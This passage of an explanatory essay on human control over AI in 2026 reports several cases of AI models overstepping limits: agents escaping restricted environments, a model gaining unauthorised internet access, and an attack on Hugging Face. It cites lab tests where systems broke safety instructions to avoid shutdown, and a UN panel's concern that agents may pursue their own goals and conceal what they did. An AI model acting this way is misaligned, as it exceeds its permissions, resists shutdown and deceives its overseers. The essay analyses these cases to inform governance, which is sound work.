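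The share of text is a poor measure of influence, however, because a one-page plan can direct a month of work. When a researcher chooses between two projects after reading an agent's summary of the results, the agent may have influenced the choice by what it left out, and the figures would not show this. The figures also all come from the company itself, which used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded.

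Anthropic's figures show a faster change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Despite the increase, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. OpenAI similarly warns that overall progress probably lags behind its measures of activity, because research also depends on computing power and on the tasks that are hardest to automate. So far, the figures are evidence against the idea that AI research has escaped the control of the people doing it. If AI systems kept taking over the work at this speed, Anthropic's supervisors would soon have far more AI-led work to check.

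Control also depends on whether AI companies can steer the systems they build. The UN panel's July report, as quoted in The Citizen, found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and it mentions laboratory tests in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean systems usually disobey. Hospitals have no guarantee that a surgeon will follow instructions either, but they have much longer experience of how surgeons behave and what makes them fail.

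Most countries have little influence over AI. The Indian Express article *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the UN panel's figures for 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. The panel counted dozens of instruments for building ethics and human rights into AI, but found that they rarely measure whether anything has improved in practice. A small country's parliament can also pass a law on AI without having anyone who can examine the models it covers.

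The European Union is better placed, because companies want to sell to its 450 million people. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a serious risk and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers are means of correction in the engineer's sense, whereas a set of ethical principles is at most a goal. But in July the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, until December 2027 or later. Until the rules apply, job applicants rejected by a program have less protection than they would have had under the original timetable.

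### Stop

The companies have shown several times in 2026 that they can pause training and testing. After the break-in, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning* on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and a program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After incidents of its own, Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

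On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training of its most capable models and any tests or uses in which they could work with software tools. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

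Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to the tasks and permissions it was given. This is stronger evidence of control than a pause in training, because competitors were ready to serve the waiting customers. It also counts against the strongest version of the argument that competition leaves companies no choice.

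A pause on one model need not slow a company down much. On 7 August, after finding early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure environments. According to OpenAI's data, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. Because the other models started with far more processors, their gain made up about 85% of the Astra-class loss.

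Moving the processors was not necessarily bad for safety. The other models may have been less dangerous, and some of the remaining work on Astra tested new safeguards. But a rule against training one model controls less than it seems to, because the same processors can be used for other models. Slowing AI development as a whole would require a limit on total computing power or an agreement on what companies may do with it.

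In each of these cases, the company also decided for itself whether to pause and when to resume. OpenAI's engineers could stop the training, but a citizen who thought two weeks was too short had no way to extend the pause. The European Commission can restrict a model on the European market or have it withdrawn, but it could not order a laboratory in California to stop training a model that the laboratory did not intend to sell in Europe.

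### Reverse

A company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. It can close the gap that let an agent escape, but the effects of even a brief incident can be hard to undo. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each has to find out what the agents saw or changed, and nobody can make copied information secret again.

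During its September tests, OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released one. Here an AI system increased people's control by helping them find and repair a weakness that might have harmed millions of users. However, the repair works only where somebody installs it, and the operators of a small shop's website may not hear of it for months.

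Changes in people's abilities are harder to measure. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in about 28% of patients before AI was introduced and in about 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the drop, and it did not test whether practice would restore the doctors' skill. Practice probably would, at least while there are doctors who learned to do the examination unaided. The OpenAI team that gave up its office hours could also restart them now, because the people who used to answer the questions have only moved to other work, but that may no longer be true in ten years.

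A company that corrects a fault in its chatbot can protect future users, but it can't undo some of the harm already done. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes a passage of the July report about chatbots that reinforce whatever a user already believes. The panel links this behaviour to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The link doesn't prove that the chatbots caused these incidents, since people who are already ill may also talk to chatbots more.

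### Hold someone answerable

No human directed the individual steps of the July attack, according to the UN panel's September brief. But people at OpenAI can be responsible for it without having ordered it. They chose to test agents with advanced hacking skills, decided which runs to monitor and built the environment that failed to contain the agents. They didn't need to foresee the attack on Hugging Face to know that such agents might get out, so the case is closer to the firework maker and the dry grass than to a harm that nobody could have imagined.

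The Medicare case shows a more ordinary obstacle, which is that the people whose records a portal protects cannot demand an explanation for something they have not heard about. Even their government did not hear about it for three months. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations are a step towards answerability, but they only let those organisations ask for an explanation or compensation. Lawsuits and official investigations usually take years, so it is too early to judge how they will turn out.

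New laws may give people more control over AI. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, so outsiders there no longer depend entirely on a company's invitation to examine its safety work. An audit's value depends on the auditor's access, as the unverified repairs at OpenAI suggest. The European Commission can fine companies, which gives them a financial reason to answer its questions. Neither law automatically compensates people whose data an agent has copied.

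The US federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It could still be useful, because a company that has publicly promised an audit will be embarrassed to refuse one. However, this pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation, which are probably not the ones that most need an auditor.

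### Who could slow the pace

Around the time of the accord, Trump also said that he would never "stifle" AI and that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. Since American companies have most of the computing power, his refusal matters more than any other government's, but a later president or Congress could decide differently. Refusing to slow AI may be just as dangerous as being unable to, but people should try to change the government's decision before they look for a technical fix.

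*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both suggest that some of the people building AI believe companies and governments can still slow its development, but that no company can do it alone. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic has committed to only the first of these measures without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

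Amodei's proposals fit the race game, in which each laboratory would prefer a joint slowdown but does better by racing, whatever the other does. Evaluators inside the companies could check whether a rival had really slowed, but they would not penalize one that had not. Competition law may also get in the way, since rival companies normally break it when they agree to limit what they produce. A government that wanted them to coordinate would have to make clear that they were allowed to.

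There are reasons to be sceptical when companies ask for a slowdown. A leading company might welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, and one that says it cannot slow down alone has an excuse for carrying on. The pauses of 2026 weaken that excuse because they show that a company can stop for some weeks without losing its place, though not that it could stop for a year. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* that the law should require it and other companies to track publicly how far they have automated their own research. That request is easier to believe because the company has begun to publish such figures voluntarily.

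### The story of a takeover

In the elDiarioAR interview, Mark Coeckelbergh says the story of an AI takeover is itself a problem. Asked about recent warnings from people in the industry that AI might kill everyone before 2030, he replies that leaders of technology companies present AI as if its path were predestined and nobody could intervene. He suspects this is a marketing strategy, since a company that warns of its product's terrifying power is also advertising that power.

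The marketing explanation fits some of what companies do, but it fits less well with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which kept a product off the market, or with Amodei's essay, which asks people to intervene. A warning can also be both true and good publicity. Coeckelbergh's point about predestination is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If people picture the danger as a machine that will one day seize power, they may overlook decisions that a company or a minister is making this month, such as how long to wait before telling Australia about an intrusion.

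Coeckelbergh says that some AI systems undoubtedly fail to respect the limits set for them, and he works on such technical problems as a member of the UN panel. He also recalls that television once caused great alarm but did less harm than people had feared. He expects something similar with AI, provided that people act in time. The comparison is reassuring about AI in classrooms, which he was discussing, but less so about AI agents, which, unlike televisions, can break into a company's computers.

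His colleagues on the panel use stronger language. When the panel published its July report, its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, summed it up by saying that the pace was not slowing, power was concentrating and control was "not guaranteed". In September the panel gave two interpretations of the break-in at Hugging Face. The more ordinary one is that people neglected basic security and safeguards are falling behind what the systems can do. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

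The two interpretations call for different remedies. If the main fault was poor security, better barriers and faster alarms should prevent most repetitions, and OpenAI has spent heavily on both. If the fault lies in the training, a more capable agent may find a way around barriers that stopped its predecessor. The intrusion of 20 September came after two months of work on security, which is some evidence for the panel's more serious worry, although the model exploited a configuration error and the company contained the intrusion. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.
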